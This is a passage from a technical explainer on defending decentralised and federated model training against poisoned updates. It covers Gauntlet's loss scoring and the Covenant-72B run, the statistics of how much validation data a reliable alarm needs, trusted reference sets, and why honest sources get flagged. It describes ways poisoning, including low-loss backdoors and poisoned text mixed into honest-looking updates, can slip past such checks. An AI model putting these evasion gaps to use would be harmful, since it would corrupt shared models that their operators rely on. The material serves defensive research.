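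The sample D comes from the same public collection as the training text, so it is not strictly validation data and shares any faults in that collection. If someone had planted a false claim on thousands of web pages in the collection, an update that trained the model to repeat the claim would lower the loss on those pages and score better. LossScore can expose a participant whose update fits the collection poorly, but it cannot detect poison already in the collection.

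#### Why the test step is small

Lidin and colleagues set β below α, the learning rate for the shared model. The shared model is updated with an average of many updates, whose random errors partly cancel. One update alone is noisier, so a step size that works for the average can be too large for a single update.

Suppose s is the test step as a fraction of the learning rate, and two honest updates lower the loss by these amounts:

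- Update P: 0.010s − 0.012s²
- Update Q: 0.006s − 0.004s²

With a full step (s = 1), P scores −0.002 and Q scores 0.002, so P looks harmful. With a quarter step, P scores 0.00175 and Q scores 0.00125, so both look helpful and P ranks first. Lidin and colleagues saw the same two problems in practice, where long steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings. However, the pseudocode in their paper uses the full learning rate, so it is unclear which step the live system used.

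### Ratings instead of raw scores

Even with a small step, a participant who trains in the same way every time can get very different scores in consecutive rounds. The validator also has too little time to score everyone in every round. Averaging the scores can then be misleading, as in this example:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.020 | not scored |
| 2 | not scored | 0.006 | 0.008 |
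| Average | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

C has the lowest average, but only because the validator scored C in a round when all scores were low. In the one round that B and C shared, C did better.

Gauntlet uses only the order of the scores. In each round, the validator scores a random group of participants and treats their ranking as the result of a match. It then updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As in chess, beating a highly rated opponent raises a participant's rating more than beating a low-rated one. The ratings let the validator compare participants it has never scored in the same round.

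Lidin and colleagues simulated three participants. One trained on the default 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round and another on 800,000. The third paused for three rounds and then continued from an out-of-date model. Their raw scores fluctuated between rounds, but their ratings soon separated, and the participant training on 800,000 tokens was rated highest.

A ranking discards how much updates differ, which matters for detecting poison. An update that raises the loss by 0.001 and one that ruins the model can each rank last, and each would lower its sender's rating by the same amount. Like SafeFL's median cut-off, ratings only compare participants with one another, so they are a reasonable basis for pay but not for flagging poisoned updates.

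### Catching copied work

Participants publish their updates where others can read them. LossScore alone would reward someone who copied a good update and submitted it before the deadline, or who registered several times and submitted the same update under each name.

To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant a different part of the text in every round and calculates LossScore twice, once on the assigned text and once on random text. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others. For example, an honest update might lower the loss by 0.005 on its owner's assigned text and by 0.003 on random text. If a second participant submits a copy of that update, the validator tests it on the second participant's assigned text, where it has no such advantage because it was trained on a different text.

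One comparison can go either way by chance, so the validator keeps a running average:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is 1 if the difference is positive and −1 if it is negative, and γ controls how slowly the average changes. If an honest participant's difference is positive in 80 per cent of tests, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier's difference is positive about half the time, so μ stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies μ by the rating to get a participant's overall score, so a copier's score stays low however good the copied update is.

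This check provides evidence that a participant trained on the assigned text, but not that they trained only on that text. A participant who mixed in poisoned text could still pass.

### Fast checks

Measuring losses takes several runs of the model per participant, so the validator checks a larger group in cheaper ways. It penalises participants who send no update, miss a short submission window or use the wrong format. It also tests whether each participant is working from the current shared model. For this, participants send two values from each of the model's tensors (the arrays that hold its parameters), and the validator calculates:

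SyncScore = average difference from the validator's values / α

Gauntlet keeps only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so each parameter moves up or down by α in a round. Dividing the average difference by α therefore gives a rough count of how many rounds a participant's model is out of sync. If α is 0.001 and the average difference is 0.004, the SyncScore is 4, which is above the limit of 3.

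Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24 per cent of its earlier value. Lidin and colleagues consider synchronisation essential to loss scoring. In an earlier version, they let the models diverge and could not easily tell whether a bad score came from the update or from differences between the models.

### Pay and influence

The validator pays each participant in proportion to the square of the gap between their overall score and the lowest one. If three participants are 0, 10 and 20 points above the lowest score, they receive 0, 20 and 80 per cent of the payment. Squaring encourages someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) to run one strong participant instead of ten weak ones.

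Influence on the shared model follows a simpler rule. Gauntlet averages the updates of the highest-scoring participants with equal weight and ignores the rest.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds on FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web pages. In each round, the validator scored five participants and averaged the updates of the top 15.

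At least ten of the 15 updates therefore entered the shared model because of their senders' earlier results, without a loss score of their own. Zeno, by contrast, scores every update before averaging any of them. If 20 participants are active and the validator picks five at random each round, a given participant has a 75 per cent chance of not being scored in any one round and a 24 per cent chance of not being scored for five rounds in a row.

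The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. Both models answered 51.0 per cent of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning, the finished model scored 71.4 per cent and the conventional one 71.9.

The two models may have been trained on different amounts of text. The conventional run used 120 billion tokens, while Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the open run used between 100 and 200 billion. The open run's loss fell faster in the first half of training, which they took as a sign that payment had encouraged participants to process more text or improve their settings.

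### Covenant-72B

Only approved participants could contribute to INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two other models trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger run that was open to anyone with suitable hardware. The run used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes on their own machines and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates.

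The table compares the model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on 2 trillion tokens and released in 2023. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B before its final phase | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
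|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B was competitive with a model of similar size trained on almost twice as much text. On MMLU, it was 3.1 points behind that model before the final phase of training and ahead afterwards. That phase used about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics.

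### Whether Gauntlet caught any poison

The competitive final model shows that training succeeded despite open participation, but not that Gauntlet detected poisoning, because nobody knows how much poisoning there was. Participants earned money by improving the model, so perhaps none of them tried to poison it. If some did, averaging may have diluted their updates, or the poisoning may have changed the model without affecting its results on these tests.

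Neither paper reports a controlled poisoning test, which would add participants with deliberately poisoned updates and count how many of those updates reached the shared model. The simulation with three participants came closest, but it covered only extra training text and an out-of-date model.

The number of rejected updates doesn't show how many were bad, because Lidin and colleagues do not break the rejections down by cause. In an average round of the Covenant-72B run, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator used 16.9. Some of the others had failed a check or sent low-quality work. But the operators also capped contributors at 20 and kept more participants active than they needed, so that a replacement was always ready.

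The Gauntlet paper acknowledges two remaining risks. The system may fail to detect malicious behaviour at all, as could happen with a backdoor that barely changes the loss on ordinary text. A participant may also do damage with a single bad update before losing influence.

The paper gives the example of an update so large that it overwhelms all the others. LossScore may not expose such an update, because the validator also keeps only the signs of the entries when it scores an update, and multiplying every entry by 1,000 changes neither the signs nor the score. Gauntlet instead rescales all updates to the same size before averaging them, and the Covenant-72B run rescaled them relative to their median size.

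In the first run, this limited each participant's share of the average to one fifteenth. Lidin and colleagues observed that it greatly reduced the effect of faulty participants, though they gave no figures. A harmful update of ordinary size still makes up one fifteenth of the average.

#### The dispute over Bittensor

The public dispute that followed Covenant-72B was about control of the network, not poisoning. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network and of suspending token payments to the company's projects (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

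Both men co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. Gauntlet relies on payment to attract honest work, so a dispute over who controls the payments can affect who takes part, even if the loss scores are accurate.

### Where before-and-after scoring does not fit

Gauntlet works because every participant holds the whole model and returns an update to all of it. In pipeline training, each participant holds only some of the model's layers. Those layers cannot predict a word by themselves, so the validator needs everyone else's layers to measure a participant's effect on the loss. A participant can also corrupt the intermediate results that pass between layers, which affects training before any end-of-round score.

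In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Outsiders supplied 330 nodes, which held only middle layers. The operator ran the first and last layers and calculated the loss. Separate programs chose the text and sent it through the layers, so the outside nodes could not choose poisoned examples. They could, however, have returned false results.

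The main safeguard was an admission check that each node was running unmodified software. Avraham and colleagues acknowledged that the operator could not directly confirm that a node was doing its assigned work after it joined. The model's training loss stayed close to that of a comparison run on a central cluster, but as with Covenant-72B, this does not show whether anyone tried to interfere.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the peer-to-peer defence of the same name, used trusted verifiers between the layers to compare each participant's intermediate results with a running average. This protected training in tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters, although some less damaging manipulations went undetected.

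In shared reinforcement learning, participants send completions, which are answers written by their copies of the model. Each node calculates its own update from everyone's completions, so the validator has no update from any one participant to test.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested two substitutes: checking how probable each answer is under the recipient's own model, and having another language model judge it. The probability check is suitable mainly when all nodes have the same model. Neither method could filter out answers that were correct but needlessly long.

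## How much validation data a reliable alarm needs

Every method described so far acts on a difference between scores. Part of any such difference is due to chance, because a validator with other examples would have measured slightly different scores. School mathematics is enough to estimate how large the chance part is likely to be, and so how many validation examples a reliable alarm needs.

### The standard error of a score

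Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 per cent of all the X-rays it could ever meet. On a random sample of 1,000, it will rarely get exactly 900 right. The standard error is the typical gap between the measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of examples. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. The measured accuracy is within about two standard errors of the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time, so any measurement from 88 to 92 per cent would be normal. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

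The formula assumes that the examples are independent, and it can greatly understate the standard error when they are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that gets one question about a passage wrong is more likely to get others about it wrong. The correct standard error was three times what a formula that assumes independence gave, so the questions provided about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A hospital with several X-rays of each patient has the same problem.

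### Comparing two models on the same examples

An alarm depends on the difference between two scores. If the validator tests each model on its own random sample of 1,000 X-rays, the sampling errors of 0.95 points in each score combine to √(0.95² + 0.95²) = 1.34 points in the difference. Testing both models on the same X-rays removes much of this error, because an X-ray that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

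For each example, the validator subtracts one model's result (1 if correct, 0 if not) from the other's. The answer is 0 unless exactly one of the models is right. If this happens on a share d of the examples, the squared differences average d, and the standard error of the difference is approximately:

√(d/n)

With d = 4 per cent and n = 1,000, this is 0.63 points, less than half the error with separate samples. (The exact formula subtracts the square of the average difference from d, which hardly matters when the difference is a point or two.)

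*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two language models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when the models are tested on separate samples of problems, and by 8 points when they are tested on the same problems. Using the same examples should help more when comparing two versions of a shared model one round apart, since they agree on far more examples than two unrelated models do.

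### How many examples a given drop requires

The validator raises an alarm when the drop exceeds a cut-off. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard errors above zero. To detect a true drop of Δ 90 per cent of the time, the cut-off must also be 1.282 standard errors below Δ. These two numbers, z_α and z_β, come from the normal distribution (the bell curve). Δ must therefore be at least z_α + z_β standard errors, which gives:

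n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² d/Δ²

For a one-point drop with d = 0.04, n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.04/0.01², or about 3,400 examples.

| True drop in accuracy | Examples needed (d = 0.04) |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 860 |
| 1 point | 3,400 |
| 0.5 points | 13,700 |
| 0.1 points | 343,000 |

With 200 validation images, the same test would detect a one-point drop only 17 per cent of the time. Miller uses an equivalent formula for differences in either direction, so it requires slightly more examples than a poisoning alarm, which only has to detect drops. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, including the adjustment for related examples.

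Damage to a single class is easier to detect from accuracy on that class than from overall accuracy. Suppose poisoning lowers accuracy by 10 points on one class in ten, and the two models differ in correctness on 14 per cent of that class's examples. By the formula, detecting this drop takes 120 examples of the class, or 1,200 in total if all classes are equally common. Overall accuracy falls by only one point, which takes 3,400 examples to detect if the models differ in correctness on 4 per cent of all examples.

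The formula covers chance in which validation examples are chosen, but training is also partly random. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the last 30 saved versions of billion-parameter language models on the same science questions, and accuracy ranged over 1.7 points. No amount of validation data would remove this variation. A validator has to measure it in honest rounds and set the cut-off above it.

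### Why loss often needs fewer examples

Loss can reveal damage that changes no diagnoses and so leaves accuracy the same. The sample-size formula also works for loss with s² in place of d, where s² is the variance across examples of the change in loss. If the average loss rises by 0.01 and s is 0.08, the validator needs about 550 examples.

Heineman and colleagues measured this advantage on language models trained on 25 different text collections. For each of 30 tests, they divided the spread of scores between models by the variation among the last few saved versions of one model. A high ratio means differences due to the training data are large compared with random changes. Replacing accuracy and similar scores with a form of loss on the correct answers raised the ratio for the 30-test average from 10.0 to 31.5. On school mathematics problems, which models of this size rarely solve, the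 ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0.

However, common loss functions penalize confident mistakes very heavily, so a few odd or mislabelled examples can dominate the average loss. This makes s large and can cancel the advantage of using loss.

### Dilution in the average

If a server averages 100 local models with equal weight, replacing an honest model with a poisoned one moves each parameter of the average by a hundredth of the difference between the two models. For small parameter changes, the loss changes roughly in proportion, so one model's effect on the shared score is about a hundredth of what it would be if the model were scored alone.

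This makes poisoning very hard to see in the shared model's history. Suppose a poisoned local model is 2 points less accurate than an honest one. The validator needs about 860 examples to detect this by testing the local model. In the shared model the drop is 0.02 points, but successive versions still differ on 4 per cent of examples because of the other updates, so detecting the drop takes 8.6 million examples.

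Comparing the shared model with and without the suspect update works better, since both versions include the same 99 other updates. If the drop and the disagreement d both shrink a hundredfold, a test of accuracy needs about 86,000 examples. A test of loss may need no more examples than before, because the change in loss shrinks by the same factor on every example, so its average and spread also shrink by that factor. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' results, in which loss-based rejection did better than error-rate rejection with 100 validation examples.

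An attacker can undo the dilution by scaling up the update, but that also makes the damage visible in the shared score.

### False alarms add up

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a server that tests 100 honest sources in each of 100 rounds runs 10,000 tests and raises an average of 500 false alarms, or five per source. If the tests are independent, an honest source has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through all 100 rounds without a flag.

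Most flags can be wrong even in a single round with poisoned sources. Suppose 2 of 100 sources are poisoned, and the test flags 90 per cent of poisoned sources and 5 per cent of honest ones. On average, it flags 1.8 poisoned sources and 4.9 honest ones, so only 27 per cent of its flags are right.

A stricter cut-off fixes this and needs only a fairly modest amount of extra validation data. All the figures in the table are for a one-point drop, d = 0.04 and 90 per cent detection.

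| False-alarm rate per test | Examples needed | False alarms in 10,000 honest tests | Share of flags that are right (2 poisoned in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,400 | 500 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 50 | 79% |
| 0.0005% | 13,000 | 0.05 | over 99% |

The last row applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm (here 5 per cent) by the number of tests. Reducing the false-alarm rate per test by a factor of 10,000 requires less than four times as many examples.

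An operator who can tolerate a few mistaken flags may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are wrong. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses each source's p-value, the chance that an honest source would score at least that badly. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the acceptable rate and m is the number of sources. It then flags the first k sources in the ranking.

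With 100 sources and q = 10 per cent, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0015 and 0.02, and no later p-value is within its limit, the procedure flags two sources. Bonferroni would flag only one, because its limit is 0.001 for every source.

Reliable p-values are hard to obtain for models with many parameters. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids them by splitting each machine's data into two halves and measuring how each half departs from a robust average. A corrupted machine's two departures point in the same direction, while an honest machine's are random and point in opposite directions about as often as in the same one. The number of machines with strong disagreement therefore estimates how many honest machines show equally strong agreement by chance. If 20 machines are flagged for exceeding the cut-off for agreement and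 2 show equally strong disagreement, about 2 of the 20 flags are probably wrong.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to peer-to-peer networks. It compares gradients, not validation scores, and assumes that fewer than half of the machines are corrupt and that all honest machines draw data from the same distribution. An honest children's hospital would violate the last assumption and look corrupt, because both halves of its data would differ from the average in the same way.

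### Evidence from several rounds

A validator can also wait for repeated flags before acting. Valadi and colleagues disconnected a node after three flags in ten rounds. If an honest node has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged in each round, it has about a 1 per cent chance of being flagged at least three times in ten. A poisoned node that the test catches only half the time has a 95 per cent chance of reaching three flags. Waiting therefore lowers both error rates, provided that errors are independent from round to round.

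Validation results from different rounds aren't independent if the validator uses the same examples every time, as with the nine or so held-out patients at Site 48. Wang makes the same point about training curves, which plot a model's score on fixed questions as training proceeds. A steady gap between two curves does not show that the gap would persist on other questions. Using fresh validation examples in each round solves the problem but uses up labelled data quickly.

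Phones and other devices that take part only occasionally provide too few observations. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, apply a formula like the earlier one to the number of rounds in which a node must be seen:

K ≥ (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ²/‖b‖²

Here σ is the noise in one observation and ‖b‖ is the size of the attacker's consistent bias. The subscript α/2 means the test covers bias in either direction, which raises the first number to 1.960 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the bias is half as large as the noise, 90 per cent detection takes about 42 observations. A node that joins one round in ten needs about 420 rounds to supply them. Behfar and Mortier instead propose training several models on different random groups of nodes and looking for one that differs from the rest in its parameters or validation loss.

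Tests designed for continuous monitoring can limit false alarms over a whole training run. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulated attacks in which five of ten nodes changed their parameters at step 250 of 500. Its test raised a false alarm in 4.6 per cent of runs without an attack. It detected 17 per cent of the smallest attacks and 97 per cent of attacks twice that size. It always detected the largest attacks, but even these took about 85 steps on average to trigger an alarm.

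### Two groups that accuse each other

More validation data from the same sources cannot settle some disagreements about which sources are poisoned. Suppose five of ten hospitals label pneumonia as 1 and healthy patients as 0, and the other five do the reverse. Each hospital's model scores 90 per cent on data from its own group and 10 per cent on data from the other, so each group concludes that the other is poisoned. The pattern of scores would be the same if the two groups were swapped, so even a million more validation examples from these hospitals would make both groups more certain without showing which is right.

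*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the general form of the problem. If half of a dataset is real and the fake half has the same shape but a different average, no method can tell which half is real without outside information. One option is to assume that most sources are honest, which settles a split of six hospitals to four but not one of five to five. The other is to use a trusted reference set.

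#### How little trusted data can be enough

Charikar and colleagues called the second option semi-verified learning. The learner has a large dataset in which only an unknown part, possibly much less than half, comes from the real distribution, and the rest may be anything. It also has a few examples verified to come from the real distribution. The learner can often use the untrusted data to narrow the possible answers to a short list, then use the verified examples to choose one.

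Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified examples. In the ten-hospital example, two candidates always give opposite answers. Testing them on one verified X-ray identifies the right model 90 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over five X-rays raises this to 99 per cent. Each extra verified example cuts the chance of choosing a wrong candidate by a roughly constant factor, so doubling the number of candidates requires only a few more examples.

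Chen, Compton and colleagues proved in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) that a learner can estimate the average of bell-shaped data to any chosen accuracy with a number of verified points that does not grow with the number of dimensions. But this requires an enormous amount of untrusted data, and the best possible trade-off between verified and untrusted data is still unknown.

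These algorithms read the untrusted points directly, which a federated server cannot do. But the server can use a small trusted set to choose between very different models. Five X-rays are enough to reject a model trained on reversed labels, but detecting a one-point drop in performance takes thousands.

### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a small reference set to decide how much weight to give each source's data, without assuming an honest majority. They measure a source's quality by its discrepancy:

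dᵢ = the largest value of |loss of h on source i's data − loss of h on the target data|, over all models h of the chosen type

If a hospital has reversed every label, a model that is right on 90 per cent of the reference set is right on only 10 per cent of the hospital's data, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8. The discrepancy takes the worst case over every model that could have been trained, so it can expose a difference that a validation score misses because the score tests only the model the source trained.

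For questions with two possible answers, the learner can estimate the discrepancy by reversing the labels of the reference set, merging it with the source's data and training a model on both. If the source's labels agree with the original reference labels, the merged data are contradictory and no simple model can fit them. If the source's labels are also reversed, one model can fit all the data, and the discrepancy is large.

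#### Choosing the weights

The weights αᵢ are positive or zero and add up to 1. With mᵢ as the number of examples from source i and Σ as a sum over all sources, the method chooses the weights that minimise:

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces random error. The learner sets λ, which balances the two terms, by trying several values on the reference data.

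Suppose sources A, B and C each have 1,000 examples and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. With λ = 1, equal weights give 0.167 + 0.018 = 0.185, A alone gives 0.082, and A and B together give 0.072, which is the minimum. With λ = 100, random error matters enough that equal weights beat A and B together. A very large λ in effect weights each source in proportion to the amount of data it supplies.

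#### The guarantee

Let ĥ be the model that minimises the weighted training loss, and h* the best model of the same type for the real task. With probability at least 1 − δ:

loss of ĥ ≤ loss of h* + 4 Σ αᵢRᵢ + 2 Σ αᵢdᵢ + 6M√(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

M is the largest possible loss, and Rᵢ measures how easily models of this type fit random noise in source i's data. The bound holds for any corruption and any number of corrupt sources, because corruption affects it only through the discrepancies.

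The theorem is a better guide to choosing weights than to predicting errors, because its last term alone is about 0.20 for A and B in the example at 95 per cent confidence. It also uses the true discrepancies, while the algorithm must estimate them from samples. A neural network flexible enough to memorise both the source's data and the reversed reference set would give every source, honest or not, the maximum discrepancy. Konstantinov and Lampert used simple linear models in their experiments, which are much less prone to this problem.

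#### What the method must be able to see

The learner never has to read a source's records, but it needs more cooperation from sources than a validator who scores finished models does. If the reference set can be shared, each source calculates and reports its own discrepancy. A dishonest source could report a falsely low value, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation in secure hardware. If the reference set must stay private, the learner sends each source a series of candidate models and receives gradients calculated on that source's data. The learner needs a separate discrepancy for each source, so it cannot use secure aggregation to hide these gradients in a sum.

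#### Results with small reference sets

One experiment classified reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. For each product, the learner had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. The error rate averaged 28.9 per cent with the chosen weights, 30.1 per cent with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 per cent with all reviews weighted equally.

Another experiment used animal photographs, with a reference set of 500 images and 59 sources of 500 images each. The corruptions included shuffled labels, blurring and dead pixels, applied to 85 classification tasks. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupt, the method did significantly better than using the reference set alone in 442 of 510 combinations of task and corruption, and never significantly worse. Methods based on medians worked reasonably well only while fewer than half of the sources were corrupt.

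The experiments measured the quality of the final model, not how many corrupt sources received a low weight. Konstantinov and Lampert left open how the benefit depends on the size of the reference set.

### When validation data run short

Lanier and colleagues varied the amount of validation data in Learned Neighbor Trust, the peer-to-peer method in which each node learns how much to rely on its neighbours' predictions. A node cannot train on the examples it sets aside for validation, so more validation data leaves less for training. The gain in the table is the improvement over the model each node trained alone before collaborating.

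| Share of labelled data used for validation | Final accuracy | Gain from collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.822 | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 0.841 | 5.7 points |
| 20% | 0.865 | 9.5 points |
| 30% | 0.855 | 9.0 points |

When nodes held out 5 per cent of their data for validation, each had about 50 examples to validate on. An accuracy of 80 per cent then has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the standard error is larger for a single class. Nodes could not distinguish good neighbours from bad ones, so they relied mostly on themselves. When they held out 30 per cent, the loss of training data outweighed the benefit of better estimates.

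Small validation sets can also make a safety check counterproductive. In this method, a node learns less from its neighbours when their combined predictions do worse than its own on its validation data. With about 50 examples, turning the check off raised accuracy from 0.825 to 0.835. The difference is small for three runs, but Lanier and colleagues plausibly attribute it to noise, which sometimes made the check block useful learning. All the nodes were honest, so the experiment could not measure how much the check would help against an attacker. Lanier and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm from badly estimated trust weights. For m validation examples, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

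### Conditions for a reliable alarm

An operator can check most of the following before training starts:

- Someone has specified the smallest drop worth catching, and the validation set is large enough to detect it given how often honest versions of the model disagree.
- The count of examples reflects independent cases, such as patients instead of X-rays.
- The validator compares models on the same examples and uses loss where possible.
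- The comparison isolates one source or a small group. If only the shared model is visible, the operator accepts that it will reveal only large or widespread damage.
- The cut-off allows for the normal variation between honest rounds and sources.
- The false-alarm rate takes account of the total number of tests and the likely number of poisoned sources.
- Evidence from several rounds counts as independent only if the validation examples are new.
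- The operator can name what breaks a tie between two groups that accuse each other: a trusted reference set or an assumed honest majority.

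## Why honest sources get flagged

More validation data reduces false alarms caused by chance, but it doesn't help an honest source whose update really lowers the score. Such drops happen mainly because the nodes' data differ.

### A hospital with a rare disease

Suppose the ten hospitals train a model to tell ten chest diseases apart, and only hospital E treats many patients with one rare disease. E's update raises the shared model's accuracy on that disease by 30 points. It also lowers accuracy on everything else by 0.5 points, because E's unusual mix of patients pulls the model slightly away from the common diseases. If the rare disease makes up 1 per cent of the validation set, overall accuracy changes by:

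0.01 × 30 − 0.99 × 0.5 = −0.195 points

The server sees a fall of about 0.2 points, so E looks harmful.

Whether E is flagged depends on the mix of diseases in the validation set. If the rare disease makes up 1.6 per cent of the set, E's update leaves accuracy unchanged. If all ten diseases are equally common, the same update raises accuracy by 2.55 points. Neither mix is correct in general, so the operator has to decide how much the rare disease matters.

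The scores for individual diseases make it easier to tell E from a poisoned source. E's update produces one large gain and nine small losses. Relabelling one disease as another usually produces a large loss on one or two diseases and little change elsewhere, while random labels tend to lower accuracy on all of them. But a rule based only on the worst class, like FLShield's, could still rank E last, because E's lowest score is negative.

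A hospital that has never treated one of the ten diseases is harder to clear, because its model may partly forget that disease and show one large loss, as a model trained on flipped labels would. The wrong answers can help distinguish the two cases. A model that has forgotten pneumonia will probably spread the missed cases over several diseases, whereas a model trained to call pneumonia bronchitis will label most of them bronchitis.

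Making the alarm less sensitive for every source is risky because models become more susceptible to attack as the nodes' data become more different, according to *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021). The paper also reports that this effect can be much more severe than the accompanying loss of accuracy.

### Other innocent causes

**Classes missing from the validation set.** If the validation set contains no cases of the rare disease, the server measures only E's nine small losses, which look like weak untargeted poisoning. The operator can compare the diseases each hospital treats with those in the validation set, and ask a hospital with the missing cases to test the update.

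An honest source may be flagged because its cases are harder or its instruments are noisier. For example, intensive-care units often X-ray patients in bed with portable machines, which give less clear images. A model trained on these images may do worse on every disease, much like a model trained on random labels. A second doctor can reread a sample to find out whether the images or the labels are the problem. The doctor will hesitate over many of the images if they are unclear, but will disagree with the labels even on clear images if the labels are wrong.

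**Unstable early training.** In the first rounds, honest updates can improve one class while damaging another, which can look like an attack. Andreina and colleagues switched BaFFLe on late for this reason. If early training is the cause, most sources' scores will fluctuate in the same rounds and then settle. A poisoned source's scores are more likely to keep differing from the rest.

An honest source can be flagged because its population has changed. If a hospital opens a children's ward, its score on the old validation data may drop overnight, as if someone had compromised it that day. The operator can check the date of the drop against the hospital's records and test the hospital's model on new cases labelled by an outside doctor. If the change is genuine, the hospital's model should do better on these cases than the shared model does.

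**Faulty hardware or settings.** A learning rate that is too high produces an oversized update, like one an attacker has scaled up. A program that swaps the codes for "healthy" and "pneumonia" has the same effect as deliberate label flipping. The operator can send every hospital the same few test images and compare how their programs process them. A fault may also appear after a software change and disappear when someone corrects that change.

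*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes that nodes prove which software they are running. Such a proof can rule out a tampered training program, but not a faulty scanner or wrong labels.

### What exclusion costs

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable for any rule that guarantees protection against a fixed number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves this with a case in which seven hospitals send 0 and three send 1. A rule that guarantees protection against three attackers must return 0, because the three could be attackers and the other seven agree. But if all ten are honest, the right answer is their average, 0.3.

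The proof measures the squared error relative to the variance of the honest values. Here that is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43. In general, the guaranteed limit on this ratio cannot be lower than:

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

In this formula, n is the number of nodes, f is the actual number of attackers and f̂ is the number the rule is set to withstand. With ten honest hospitals, the limit is at least 0.11 if the rule is set to withstand one attacker and 0.67 if it is set to withstand four. Setting the rule to withstand more attackers therefore reduces the influence of honest minorities.

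In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023), Yan, Zhang and colleagues measured how excluding honest nodes affects the shared model's accuracy. They call honest nodes with unusual updates "benign outliers". The table gives the model's accuracy when there was no attack, so any exclusion was a mistake. The nodes in FEMNIST hold characters written by different people, so their data differ naturally.

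| Rule | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | FEMNIST (handwriting) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.661 | 0.824 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.661 | 0.822 |
| Median | 0.658 | 0.790 |
| Krum | 0.516 | 0.686 |
| FLTrust | 0.634 | 0.824 |
| RECESS | 0.655 | 0.823 |

Krum lost about 14 points on both datasets. The median lost almost nothing on CIFAR-10 but more than 3 points on FEMNIST. The trimmed mean lost almost nothing on either, but an average over all test examples can hide a large loss for a few nodes.

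#### Which honest nodes lose out

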